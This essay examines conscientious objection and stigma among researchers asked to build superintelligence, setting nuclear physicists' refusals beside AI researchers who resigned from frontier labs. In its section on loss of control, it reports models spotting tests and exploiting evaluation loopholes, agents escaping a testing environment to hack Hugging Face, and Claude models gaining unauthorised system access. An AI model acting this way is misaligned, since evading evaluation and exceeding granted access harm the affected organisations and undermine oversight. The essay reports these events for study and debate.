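# Professional stigma and conscientious objection among researchers asked to build superintelligence

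## Who is being asked to build superintelligence, and what refusing means

Conscientious objection is the refusal, on moral grounds, to do work that an employer, a state or a profession asks for. Familiar examples are conscripts who refuse to serve and doctors who refuse to perform a particular procedure. In artificial intelligence, the term fits a few researchers who have declined to help build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, because they think the companies building it may be unable to direct it or stop it. One of them is Jacob Coxon, who left the company Anthropic in September 2026. Professional stigma, which is related but separate, is a loss of standing among colleagues because of the work a person does. Physicists and doctors have a much longer history with both than AI researchers do.

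### Superintelligence and the companies pursuing it

Nobody has built a superintelligence yet, but many leading AI companies openly aim to do so within the coming decade, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition with more than 71,000 signatures. The petition describes the goal as systems that would outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks", while the institute's press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, says "most cognitive tasks". OpenAI also uses the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, for AI that can outdo humans at most economically valuable work, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* explains. These differences matter to researchers who promise not to build superintelligence, because those who swear off AI that beats everyone at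 most tasks have to stop earlier, perhaps years earlier, than those who swear off only AI that beats everyone at all of them.

Many critics would accept a superintelligence that people could control. The petition calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public support. So the dispute is largely about uncontrolled superintelligence, meaning a system its builders cannot reliably direct or stop.

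The companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of California's law on advanced AI, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning, and a large frontier developer as one with yearly revenue above $500 million. Few organisations can work at that scale. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers.

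The people in a position to refuse are also few. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). That figure includes sales and legal staff.

### Why its builders fear losing control

Developers train an AI model on enormous numbers of examples rather than writing it line by line like ordinary software. An algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, or weights, between the model's simulated neurons until its output improves. Researchers still understand the inner workings of the resulting models poorly, so developers rely heavily on tests. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and find loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Companies also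 increasingly run models as agents, which use tools such as a web browser to pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision.

In this literature, loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases where people passively cede control as well as cases where systems actively undermine it, and adds that humans could cause loss of control deliberately by releasing highly autonomous systems.

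In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this. Events that summer made the judgement look less secure. Hajdari (2026) reported in *A gamble with our lives* that in July, agents built by OpenAI broke out of an internal testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a code-sharing platform. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Neither episode, as Hajdari describes it, left a system running that nobody could recover, so neither meets the definition, but in both cases models crossed boundaries that their makers had meant to hold.

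Some of the people closest to the work are frightened. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's science team on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. In September 2026 Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Axios reported both statements, and also a reason to be cautious about such warnings. The New York legislator Alex Bores observed that technology companies have long announced one thing and paid lobbyists to achieve the opposite. Hubinger's figure is also a personal judgement, and informed people disagree about how to read the evidence on future systems, much of which consists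 of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory.

### Who does what inside a lab

Capabilities research is meant to make AI systems more powerful, while safety research is meant to make them controllable or less harmful. Because of how labs build models, it is harder than these labels suggest to divide researchers into two groups, one of which could stop work while the other carried on.

To build a model, developers and data workers first collect, clean and filter data. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months while the model learns patterns from that data. Post-training refines the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can check. Engineers then connect the model to a chat window, web search and content filters, and the company releases the product and uses customers' feedback to improve it.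 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes these stages in order but notes that they overlap in practice.

Researchers who design and run the training contribute most directly to building superintelligence. Infrastructure engineers contribute almost as directly, because training can't run unless they maintain the chips and the software that connects them. Evaluators help improve a model as well as inspect it. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets its specification, and trainers use the test results to decide what to fix next. Product staff are furthest from the training run, but the revenue and feedback they bring in help make later runs possible.

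Published credits partly show how AI developers divide the work. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), on a family of models from the chip maker Nvidia, credits people under separate headings for pre-training data, architecture, pre-training software, pre-training, infrastructure, and "Evaluation, Safety and Release". It lists more than 60 people under data alone. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), on a set of open-source models, nine of the twenty people listed under evaluation also appear under pre-training or post-training. Neither project comes from the three labs named above, but *The AI Roles Continuum* (2026) describes similar mixing at large companies, where teams combine people with doctorates and people with engineering backgrounds, and Amazon and Microsoft often place scientists inside product teams.

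Safety staff are among the researchers being asked to build these systems. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists developing methods and datasets for training Claude, and designing the assistant's persona, among the team's tasks. This work is safety research in its aim, but it is also work on the product. A model that follows instructions honestly and reliably is safer and presumably easier to sell. The company's other safety work is further removed from the product. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* describes a group that stress-tests models to find out what they can do and prototypes defences against the risks.

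AI agents have begun to change what employees withhold by refusing. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 interactive agents at the company worked six times as many hours as employees, and that human attention had become the bottleneck. An engineer who refuses under those conditions withholds less coding than in 2023 and more of the judgement needed to decide what the agents should try and to check what they produce.

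### What counts as refusing

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* defines conscientious objection as "a refusal to conform to some rule, mandate, or legal directive" out of personal opposition to it. For a lab employee, the mandate is usually an assignment from a manager. Declining work counts as conscientious objection only if someone asked the employee to do it and the employee has a sincere moral reason for refusing.

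Some objectors want only a personal exemption. The encyclopedia gives the example of Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse to salute the flag but do not try to abolish the salute for everyone else. Others hope to persuade, as Henry David Thoreau did when he made his refusal to pay tax a public argument. Objection can also be lawful, and the law often protects it in the armed forces and healthcare.

Civil disobedience requires breaking the law. John Rawls defined it as a "public, non-violent and conscientious breach of law" that aims to change laws or government policies, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls his account the most widely accepted. An engineer who turns down an assignment breaks a contract at most. Philosophers disagree about whether illegal protest against a private body, such as a bank or a university, can be civil disobedience. That dispute would apply to activists who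 blocked the gates of a data centre, but not to an engineer who declined a task.

The Public Sector Integrity Commissioner of Canada's *The Sound of Silence* gives the standard definition of whistleblowing, from Near and Miceli: "disclosure by organization members (former or current) of illegal, immoral, or illegitimate practices" that their employers control. Conscientious objectors refuse to do the work, which they can do without disclosing anything, while whistleblowers may disclose such practices and keep working. Moral disagreement alone does not earn a whistleblower's legal protection. Under the main US statute for federal employees, the Government Accountability Project explains, a difference of opinion over policy is not enough. The employee must reasonably believe that the policy will lead to something like a legal violation or a substantial and specific danger to public safety.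 That statute does not cover staff at private labs, but it shows that the law can treat moral objection and whistleblowing very differently.

In a strike, workers stop together to win something from an employer, and expect to return once they have it. An objector can act alone, and may not intend to return to the task on any terms. A boycott is a refusal to deal with an organisation at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes it with legal protest, though it can also be coercive because it reduces a business's revenue. A graduate who will not apply to any frontier lab is closer to boycotting than to objecting, because no lab has yet asked her for anything. Signing an open letter, as AI company employees did in July 2026 with "Pacing the Frontier", is also legal protest, but does not involve withholding labour.

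That leaves people who change jobs for more money, a shorter commute or a better manager. From outside, their departures can look exactly like resignations on principle.

### Norms, stigma and law

A professional norm is a shared expectation about what a decent member of an occupation does, backed by the judgement of colleagues. Scientists who invent data, for example, break a norm. Stigma is a social mark that lowers a person's standing because of what they do or belong to, and it is one of the harsher ways colleagues can enforce a norm. Breaking a norm may lead to nothing more than an awkward conversation. Because stigma attaches to the person rather than to their conduct, it can fall on everyone who works at a company, whatever they do there.

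An engineer can look up who wrote a law, its date and its thresholds. The California statute requires large frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, which it defines to include some cases of a model evading its developer's control. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and civil penalties enforce these duties. A model trained with just under 10²⁶ operations falls outside the statute's definition of a frontier model. Colleagues who disapprove of a project apply no such threshold and offer no hearing or appeal, but they can disapprove of work that is legal everywhere.

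Voluntary practice sometimes becomes law. The California legislature stated in its findings, in AGORA's copy, that the major developers had already adopted risk frameworks voluntarily as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. Lawmakers therefore made publication compulsory. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a much stronger bill, which would permanently outlaw the development of superintelligence in the United States, with prison terms of up to 20 years, as Hajdari reported. Under such a law, an American engineer who declined to build superintelligence would be obeying the law. Conscientious objection is relevant only while the work is legal or someone with authority demands it.

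### Three invented researchers

Suppose Nora, Victor and Hana work on pre-training at the same lab, which plans to train a model meant to design its own successors.

Nora tells her manager that she will not work on the run, because nobody can explain how they would stop the resulting system, and she asks for other work. The lab moves her to the team that makes existing models cheaper to operate. This is conscientious objection in its simplest form, in which someone is asked to do something, refuses for a moral reason, and openly gives that reason to the person who asked. She has broken no law and revealed nothing to outsiders. Her new work still supports the company, and former teammates may still come to her with questions about the run. A critic could call that inconsistent, but her refusal is still a conscientious objection.

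Victor moves to the safety team. His new job title does not show whether he has objected. If his manager wanted him on the training run and he declined on principle, he is an objector who found a job he could accept. If the safety team had a vacancy and he thought he would do more good there, he made a career choice for moral reasons and did not refuse anything. His new duties may include preparing training data for the model that worried him. Since the lab approves of the transfer, his colleagues do not have to take it as criticism.

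Hana resigns without giving a reason and joins a rival to do pre-training there. If she left for a higher salary, she has only changed jobs. If she left because she thought her employer was reckless, the nearest concept is what philosophers call conscientious evasion, which means acting on an objection covertly. The usual example is a man who secretly dodges the draft instead of refusing to serve and facing arrest. Some philosophers take secrecy as a reason to doubt an objector's sincerity, but that seems too quick for an employee who may fear for her next job. Even if Hana's objection is sincere, it is to one company's conduct, and she is still helping to build the same kind of system.

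Only Nora has said what she is refusing, and so far she has told only her manager. A norm could not form around Hana's departure, because nobody can tell what she was refusing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when many people object, the combined effect can come close to open protest, even if each began with a private scruple. The central question about these refusals is whether the same can happen in AI, so that declining to build uncontrolled superintelligence grows from something a few individuals do for their own reasons into something researchers expect of one another, and think less of a colleague for not doing.

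## Physicists who refused weapons work, and the Pugwash conferences

Nuclear physicists have argued since the early 1940s about whether to refuse weapons work, and a few did refuse. Marnham notes in *Shadow of the Bomb* that Max Born and Lise Meitner wanted nothing to do with the wartime atomic bomb. Others joined and then left, or stayed away and then came back. Some gave up much more than others, and in one important case only a small circle knew that someone had refused.

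### Joseph Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat started work on the idea of an atomic bomb in Liverpool in 1939, under James Chadwick. He feared that Germany would build the weapon and thought the Allies had to be able to threaten retaliation. In January 1944 he arrived at Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's bomb design laboratory in New Mexico.

That March, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then fighting on the Allied side. Rotblat called this "a disagreeable shock" in *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay "Leaving the Bomb Project". Niels Bohr added to his unease by talking about a coming arms race between East and West. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, recorded in 1989, he recalled Chadwick telling him in October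 1944 that, according to Allied intelligence, the Germans were not working on a bomb. This removed his reason for being there, and he asked to leave.

Security officers then produced a dossier accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He showed that its dates were false, and the head of intelligence conceded that it was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. According to The New York Review of Books, officials threatened to arrest him if he revealed the reason. He and Chadwick agreed on the cover story that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. A box of all his research notes and letters disappeared from the train to New York, and he never got it back. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

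In *Retrospective*, Holdren describes Rotblat as the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. His colleagues, however, thought he had left because he was worried about his family. Since they didn't know about his moral objection, they couldn't follow his example, and the work continued without him.

Rotblat later asked why so few other scientists had done the same, since fear of Germany had brought many of them to Los Alamos. The reason he heard most often was scientific curiosity. People wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and planned to deal with its control afterward. Still others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat wrote that these groups together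 were a minority with a social conscience. He thought most scientists had no such scruples and were happy to let others decide how their work was used.

These are Rotblat's memories of conversations, some of them forty years old, and he was hardly neutral about the people who had stayed. Still, the first two reasons are plausible as well as convenient, because both put off the moral question until the bomb would already exist. Rotblat did not exempt himself. He wrote that he was not an absolute pacifist and could not guarantee that he would behave differently in a similar situation.

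In *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, Rotblat's biographer Brown (2025) calls the circumstances of his departure "far more complicated than the moralistic account" in the essay, though "no less noble". For example, Chadwick wanted Rotblat in Liverpool to revive the physics department and collate data from the Manhattan Project, so the refusal did not wreck his career. Rotblat helped to plan a large new particle accelerator before he moved to medical physics at St Bartholomew's Hospital in London in 1950. Chadwick warned him that he was close to election to the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, but would never be elected if he took the hospital job. The society did not elect him until he was 86. Brown attributes the delay to his desertion of nuclear physics, and it is hard to say how much his politics added to it.

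### Norbert Wiener withholds a paper

Norbert Wiener was a mathematician whose ideas on communication and control had been useful in the war. When a researcher working on guided missiles at an aircraft company asked for a copy of a paper Wiener had written for the government, he refused and published his answer in *The Atlantic Monthly*.

In *A Scientist Rebels*, Wiener (1947) argued that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had made it clear that providing scientific information is "not a necessarily innocent act". He wrote that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, and he did not want to take part, so he refused to supply a paper to a company. He admitted that this refusal was "pro forma", because the company could get the paper if it tried hard enough, though he was glad that this would not be easy. He went further by saying that he did not expect to publish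 any more work that might do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists", which for an academic means giving up some of the publications his reputation depends on.

Wiener sent the letter to other scientists so that they could decide for themselves if they received similar requests. It seems to have had little effect. In *Pure Science*, an article in an American Trotskyist newspaper, Fenwick (1947) called the refusal honourable but of limited use, and complained that most scientists were content to enjoy their new public esteem and unexpected pay rises. Fenwick had a political motive, but the complaint suggests that weapons research was raising physicists' standing in 1947.

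### The 1949 report against the hydrogen bomb

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, and pressure grew in Washington for a hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic bomb to ignite a much larger explosion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The US Atomic Energy Commission asked its committee of scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war, chaired the committee.

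All eight members of the General Advisory Committee who were present opposed the effort to build the hydrogen bomb. They explained that once designers had solved ignition, they could make the bomb as large as they liked by adding more deuterium, which is cheap (General Advisory Committee, 1949). The only limit on a bomb dropped from the air was what the plane could carry, and a bomb delivered by ship had no technical limit. The members put the chance of success within five years at better than even.

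Members of the General Advisory Committee split over how firmly to renounce the hydrogen bomb. Six, including Oppenheimer and the chemist James Conant, wrote that it might become "a weapon of genocide" and "should never be produced". Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted to tie American restraint to a pledge that other nations would also make. They thought existing instruments would probably detect a foreign test. The majority answered concerns about the Russians by arguing that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one and that the existing stock of atomic bombs was enough to retaliate with.

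This was advice, and nobody in the report threatened to withhold labour. Very few people would call those who wrote it objectors to weapons work in general, since it also urged the commission to study building more plants for bomb material and to intensify work on atomic weapons for the battlefield. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, remembered a letter in which Conant told Oppenheimer that he would have no part in the hydrogen bomb. But Bethe says in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hans Bethe's Interview (1982)* that he took this to mean Conant would vote against it in committee.

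President Truman overruled the committee in January 1950. The physicist Herbert York later judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that its members had been basically right. However, Garwin and Gottfried (2005) report in *Hans in War and Peace* that the memoirs of Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, showed that the Soviet authorities would never have considered an agreement. This weakens Fermi and Rabi's proposal more than the majority's, which did not depend on Soviet consent.

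In December 1953 the commission's general manager, K. D. Nichols, suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance, partly over his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Much of his letter (Nichols, 1953, *K. D. Nichols, General Manager, AEC, to J. R. Oppenheimer*) concerned Oppenheimer's past Communist associations. But it also listed reports that Oppenheimer had opposed the bomb on moral grounds, had sent the committee's views to senior staff at Los Alamos to turn them against it, and had helped persuade "other outstanding scientists not to work on the hydrogen-bomb project". The government treated a reported attempt to persuade colleagues to refuse the work as evidence about Oppenheimer's loyalty. He lost the hearing that followed and never regained his clearance.

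Nichols said the opposition had "definitely slowed down" the bomb. Bethe, in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, denied any delay. He said the laboratory had no workable design until early 1951, and more people would not have produced one. Both men had motives, since Nichols was building a case and Bethe was defending a friend. Bethe's version at least fits the technical history, because Stanislaw Ulam and Fermi showed in 1950 that the original design would not have worked.

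### Hans Bethe refuses and returns

Bethe himself decided in October 1949 not to join the hydrogen bomb project, and after Truman decided to go ahead with it, he argued his case in *Scientific American*. He agreed that it was better to lose one's life than one's liberty, but thought a hydrogen bomb war would destroy Americans' liberties along with a great many lives.

By the summer of 1950 Hans Bethe was working on the hydrogen bomb. He testified that he mainly hoped to prove that nobody could build one, because he thought the United States would be safer that way than if it had the bomb. Then in the spring of 1951 Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller found a method that was very likely to work, using radiation from an atomic explosion to compress the fusion fuel. Bethe now believed that the Russians would find it too and that his country should have the weapon first. Between 1951 and 1953 he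 put in more than a year at Los Alamos, where he led the theoretical work.

Hans Bethe remained uneasy about his decision to work on the hydrogen bomb. In 1954 he wrote that its development was "a calamity", according to Garwin and Gottfried. He later explained that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't, and that by being around Los Alamos he might still be a force for disarmament. *In Memoriam* (Garwin and von Hippel, 2005) quotes him as adding, "sometimes I wish I were more consistent an idealist".

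Bethe's moral argument of 1950 applied to any hydrogen bomb, whether or not the Soviets had one, but his conduct depended on whether the bomb was feasible. At the hearing, a lawyer asked whether he would have felt differently in 1949 if Teller's idea had been available then, and Bethe said that he might have. He seems to have held to his refusal while the weapon looked doubtful and given it up after one good idea from a colleague. Returning to weapons work did his career no harm. He joined President Eisenhower's science advisory committee in 1957, and President Kennedy gave him the Enrico Fermi medal in 1961.

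### The Göttingen Eighteen

In West Germany, physicists refused as a group. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's government wanted to equip its new army with tactical nuclear weapons. *Kampf dem Atomtod*, a German account of the protests, quotes Adenauer describing these weapons as nothing more than a further development of artillery. According to the University of Göttingen's *The "Göttingen Manifesto"*, leading nuclear physicists first tried to change the policy in private talks with the defence minister, Franz Josef Strauß. They went public when the talks failed.

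On 12 April 1957, eighteen West German scientists, including Otto Hahn, Werner Heisenberg and Max Born, declared that none of them would take part in making, testing or using atomic weapons. In the *Göttingen Declaration* (Bopp, Born and colleagues, 1957; text published by the University of Göttingen), they also promised to keep working on the peaceful use of atomic energy. They accepted that fear of the hydrogen bomb was helping to keep the peace, but doubted that it would do so reliably for long. They made no proposals for the great powers, but thought a small country like West Germany would be safest without nuclear weapons of any kind.

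Nobody had asked the eighteen signatories to build a bomb, so their declaration was strictly a pledge of non-participation, a public promise not to do a named kind of work. But such a request may have been a real possibility. Kollert (2000) argues that Adenauer and Strauß wanted the capacity to produce nuclear weapons in Germany, and they would have needed physicists for that. *Adenauer and the Gottingen Veto* (1957), published in The Spectator in London, took the declaration as a hint that its signatories would not help with a German bomb.

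Adenauer won a clear majority that September, and parliament still voted for atomic armament in March 1958. West Germany never built its own bomb, but it had already promised its allies in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its soil, and it kept a role in delivering American ones. The left-wing magazine Ossietzky (2017) is therefore too generous in giving the physicists and the peace movement they encouraged much of the credit for there being no West German bomb.

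The motives were mixed too. Lorenz, in a doctoral thesis on the eighteen, finds "unity in action, a diversity in the motive", and devotes a chapter to the manifesto as public relations for nuclear physics. Physicists who hoped to build reactors had good reason to distance themselves from bombs. The pledge could still be sincere, but the eighteen were renouncing work they mostly did not want, and doing so helped their work on reactors. Their eminence also made them hard to punish. The Max Planck Society's *Scientists unite for peace. The Göttingen Manifesto against nuclear weapons* now commemorates the five signatories who were members of the society.

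### How Pugwash worked

Most politically active physicists tried to influence what governments did with nuclear weapons rather than refusing to work on them, and many had started before the first bomb fell. The Atlantic's *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity* describes how Leo Szilard, James Franck and other Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago pressed for a demonstration of the bomb before its use on Japan. When that failed, they lectured, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and campaigned for civilian control of nuclear research.

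The Pugwash conferences brought this approach to scientists on both sides of the Cold War. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test covered a Japanese fishing boat in radioactive dust. Rotblat, by then a hospital physicist, worked out from an analysis of the dust that the bomb was far more powerful than he had told television viewers, and published his conclusion despite official opposition. That December his friend, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, gave a radio address on the danger, and in July 1955 Russell issued what became known as the Russell-Einstein manifesto. Albert Einstein had signed it shortly before his death, and Rotblat signed it too. The manifesto warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. It called on scientists to meet and discuss the danger and on governments to settle their disputes peacefully, but did not ask anyone to stop making weapons.

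The first meeting was in 1957 in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War came as private individuals and talked behind closed doors, so an American and a Russian could discuss an idea, such as a way of detecting secret tests, without committing their governments to it. They could then take the idea to the officials they advised, but it mattered whether those officials would listen, and they listened most readily to people with inside knowledge of the weapons. A physicist who resigned in protest might keep a clear conscience but lose the access to officials that made the meetings useful. Rotblat, who had resigned and then ran much of Pugwash from his hospital office, was an exception.

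People disagree about how much the meetings achieved. Supporters credit them with preparing the ground for the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground and the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Times Higher Education's *Keeper of the Nuclear Conscience* (2012), a review of Brown's biography, counts Rotblat among the few scientists who changed what governments thought and did about disarmament.

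Garwin and von Hippel describe the origins of both treaties without mentioning Pugwash. In their account, Bethe persuaded the White House to study a test ban and chaired the panel that designed a way to verify one. Government-appointed experts from both sides then met in 1958 and agreed on a network of 180 seismic stations, which they thought could detect underground explosions above five kilotons. Teller and his colleagues countered that the Soviets could muffle much bigger explosions in huge caverns. The two governments could not agree on the number of inspections, so underground tests stayed legal. In the missile defence debate, Bethe and Garwin published an article in 1968 showing how an attacker could overwhelm the proposed system with decoys. Congress was receptive because suburban residents of Chicago, Boston and Seattle had discovered that the army planned to put nuclear-armed interceptors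 near their homes.

The omission proves little, since an obituary of Bethe was bound to focus on him. The same people also often moved between official committees and private conferences. The case for Pugwash is stronger on the Soviet side. Soviet scientists had fewer ways to hear the American argument that missile defences would provoke the other side to build more missiles, and the conferences let them hear it. But it is difficult to establish what they then told their leaders and whether it mattered. Even the official route had modest results. Garwin and Gottfried, who admired Bethe, concede that the 1963 treaty "did little to slow the nuclear arms race".

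### Bethe's appeal of 1995

Fifty years after Hiroshima, Bethe, then 88, wrote a letter calling on scientists in all countries to stop creating, developing, improving and manufacturing further nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. Pugwash had avoided making such an appeal. Bethe wrote that individual scientists could still influence the development of weapons "by withholding their skills". The president of the Federation of American Scientists, which Manhattan Project veterans had founded in 1945, released the letter at a Pugwash conference in Hiroshima.

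The Federation of American Scientists had never made such a call to colleagues before. Neither had Pugwash, although one high official admitted that Pugwash had considered it. The federation's *Atomic Scientists Appeal to Colleagues* (1995) reports that observers at the conference offered an explanation: scientists find it much easier to call on governments than on their colleagues, because an appeal to colleagues implies "collegial censure" of those who disagree. This time the Pugwash Council endorsed the appeal, as did Glenn Seaborg, Herbert York and other veterans of nuclear weapons work.

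The appeal was narrower than it sounds. Bethe objected to further weapons, but he told The Christian Science Monitor in *Physicist Recalls Scientists' Attitudes About the A-Bomb* that the world could not go to zero because of "adventurous nations like Iraq and North Korea". Someone had to look after the bombs that remained. Most of the famous endorsers also had nothing to give up, because their weapons careers were long over, while a physicist halfway through such a career would have had to give up a good deal. Two years later Bethe wrote to President Clinton, in a letter that the Acronym Institute reproduces in part, urging him, the laboratory directors and their scientists to adopt the appeal, which suggests that they had not yet done so.

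### Whether weapons work became disreputable

The little evidence available suggests that the weapons laboratories did not struggle to hire good people, as they should have if physicists had come to look down on the work. An essay from the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, summarises a sociological study of Lawrence Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory. Its physicists had good salaries and a freedom to do research that reminded many of the best parts of graduate school, without the competition of a university. They came to trust in deterrence and seldom discussed the ethics of the job, which each considered privately. This second-hand summary suggests that they felt little pressure from colleagues outside, but a study of people who took the job cannot show how many others would not apply.

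The recognition these physicists received also shows that their colleagues could admire Rotblat, who left the bomb project, without thinking less of those who stayed. Oppenheimer became an international hero for the atomic bomb, and Bethe remained, in Garwin and von Hippel's words, "universally respected in the fractious physics community" after helping to build two kinds of bomb. Rotblat was recognised later, sharing the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize equally with Pugwash and receiving a knighthood in 1998.

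At the Hiroshima conference, Rotblat gave a lecture in which he apologised to the Japanese people as a scientist and said that making the atomic bombs had been unnecessary. The federation's president, who had come to promote Bethe's appeal, objected that most scholars rejected this version of history. Bethe believed that the bombing of Hiroshima had saved Japanese lives.

Physicists sometimes censured each other. Bohr harshly criticised his friend Franck for serving in the German unit that introduced chlorine gas in the First World War, and Franck came to regret his service deeply. After 1954 many physicists shunned Teller, the most enthusiastic champion of the hydrogen bomb, because of his testimony in the Oppenheimer hearing. They did not shun Bethe, who had worked on the same bomb. In the 1980s thousands of researchers refused money for missile defence, a boycott aimed at one programme.

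## AI researchers who resigned over the race to superintelligence

Since 2023, a number of well-known researchers have publicly warned about AI as they left frontier labs. They objected to different things, though journalists often group their departures as a single exodus over safety. Several thought their employer was neglecting safety, and one objected to advertising. Among the best-known cases, only Jacob Coxon's is clearly a refusal to help build superintelligence.

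### What the others objected to

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's models, left Google in May 2023, at 75, so that he could speak about the risks of AI without considering the effect on his employer. He had not refused to do anything Google asked of him. He had believed that general AI was decades away but now thought it was closer, as Lichtenberg recounts in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026), and he put the odds of a catastrophe at 10% to 20%.

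Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, complained about priorities and resources. He and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist of OpenAI, led its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI more intelligent than its makers. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power, but Lawfare quotes Leike as writing that the team had been "struggling for compute". He also wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Fortune (2024). These complaints do not amount to a refusal to build superintelligence, since Leike's team existed so that OpenAI could build it safely.

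William Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's alignment teams and left before Leike, came closer to refusing. He has written that he used to imagine himself as a physicist on the Manhattan Project, and hoped that he would have walked out as Joseph Rotblat did. But he thought a lab could be justified in racing to build a dangerous technology if it met certain conditions, such as writing down in advance when it would stop, checking how close its rivals were, and seriously trying the alternatives. Saunders saw almost no attempt at OpenAI to meet these conditions. He also lost trust in the company's leaders after the board tried and failed to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He thought a lab could not realistically shut down, but could stop making its models more intelligent and work on making them more reliable.

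Daniel Kokotajlo, who researched governance at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, had many times heard a similar justification for racing, that the lab would gather power and credibility first and use them for good later. He called this "moral debt", according to *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese commentator's summary of New York Magazine interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Some of the eight had other concerns, such as military contracts. Pamela Mishkin, who had led OpenAI's economic research, worried mainly about what AI would do to people's jobs.

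Two researchers resigned in the same week of February 2026, but neither was refusing to build superintelligence. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, wrote to colleagues that "the world is in peril" and that he had seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) describes a two-page letter, with footnotes, about interconnected crises. As tfa.ph's *AI researchers are sounding the alarm on their way out the door* points out, he did not say why he was leaving, so it would be a stretch to read the letter as a protest against any particular kind of research. Zoë Hitzig was much clearer about why she left OpenAI. The company was starting to put advertisements in ChatGPT, and she feared that it could manipulate users who had confided in the chatbot. Her objection would apply even if chatbots never became more intelligent.

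In October 2026, less than a month after Coxon left Anthropic, David Robinson resigned from OpenAI, where he had led the writing of safety reports for twelve major launches. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI relies on trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes these remarks. Robinson wanted labs to run more like nuclear power stations, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. He was asking labs to change how they build advanced AI, which a lab could in principle do.

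### Jacob Coxon's refusal

Coxon, a 27-year-old from Britain who had studied mathematics at Cambridge, spent about three years on pre-training research, joining OpenAI in 2023 and moving to Anthropic in May 2026. 不懂经 reports that the job at first felt much like any other mathematical research, and that he could leave philosophy and strategy to other people. By September he was frightened of the models he was about to help train. Researchers still had to give the AI ideas and supervise it, but he expected a coming generation of models to have ideas as good as theirs. Someone would then only need to tell the AI to do good research and let it run, and people might no longer understand or supervise what it was doing.

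Coxon told TIME, in an interview reprinted in The Bhutanese as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, that things were obviously speeding up and were not under control. A conversation with Anthropic's head of research about the plan for the following year settled the matter for him, though no single breakthrough had changed his mind. As he remembers it, some of those involved no longer expected governments to regulate in time, let alone reach an international agreement. He decided that he did not want to take part and would resign and probably tell everyone, but he had no idea what he would do after that.

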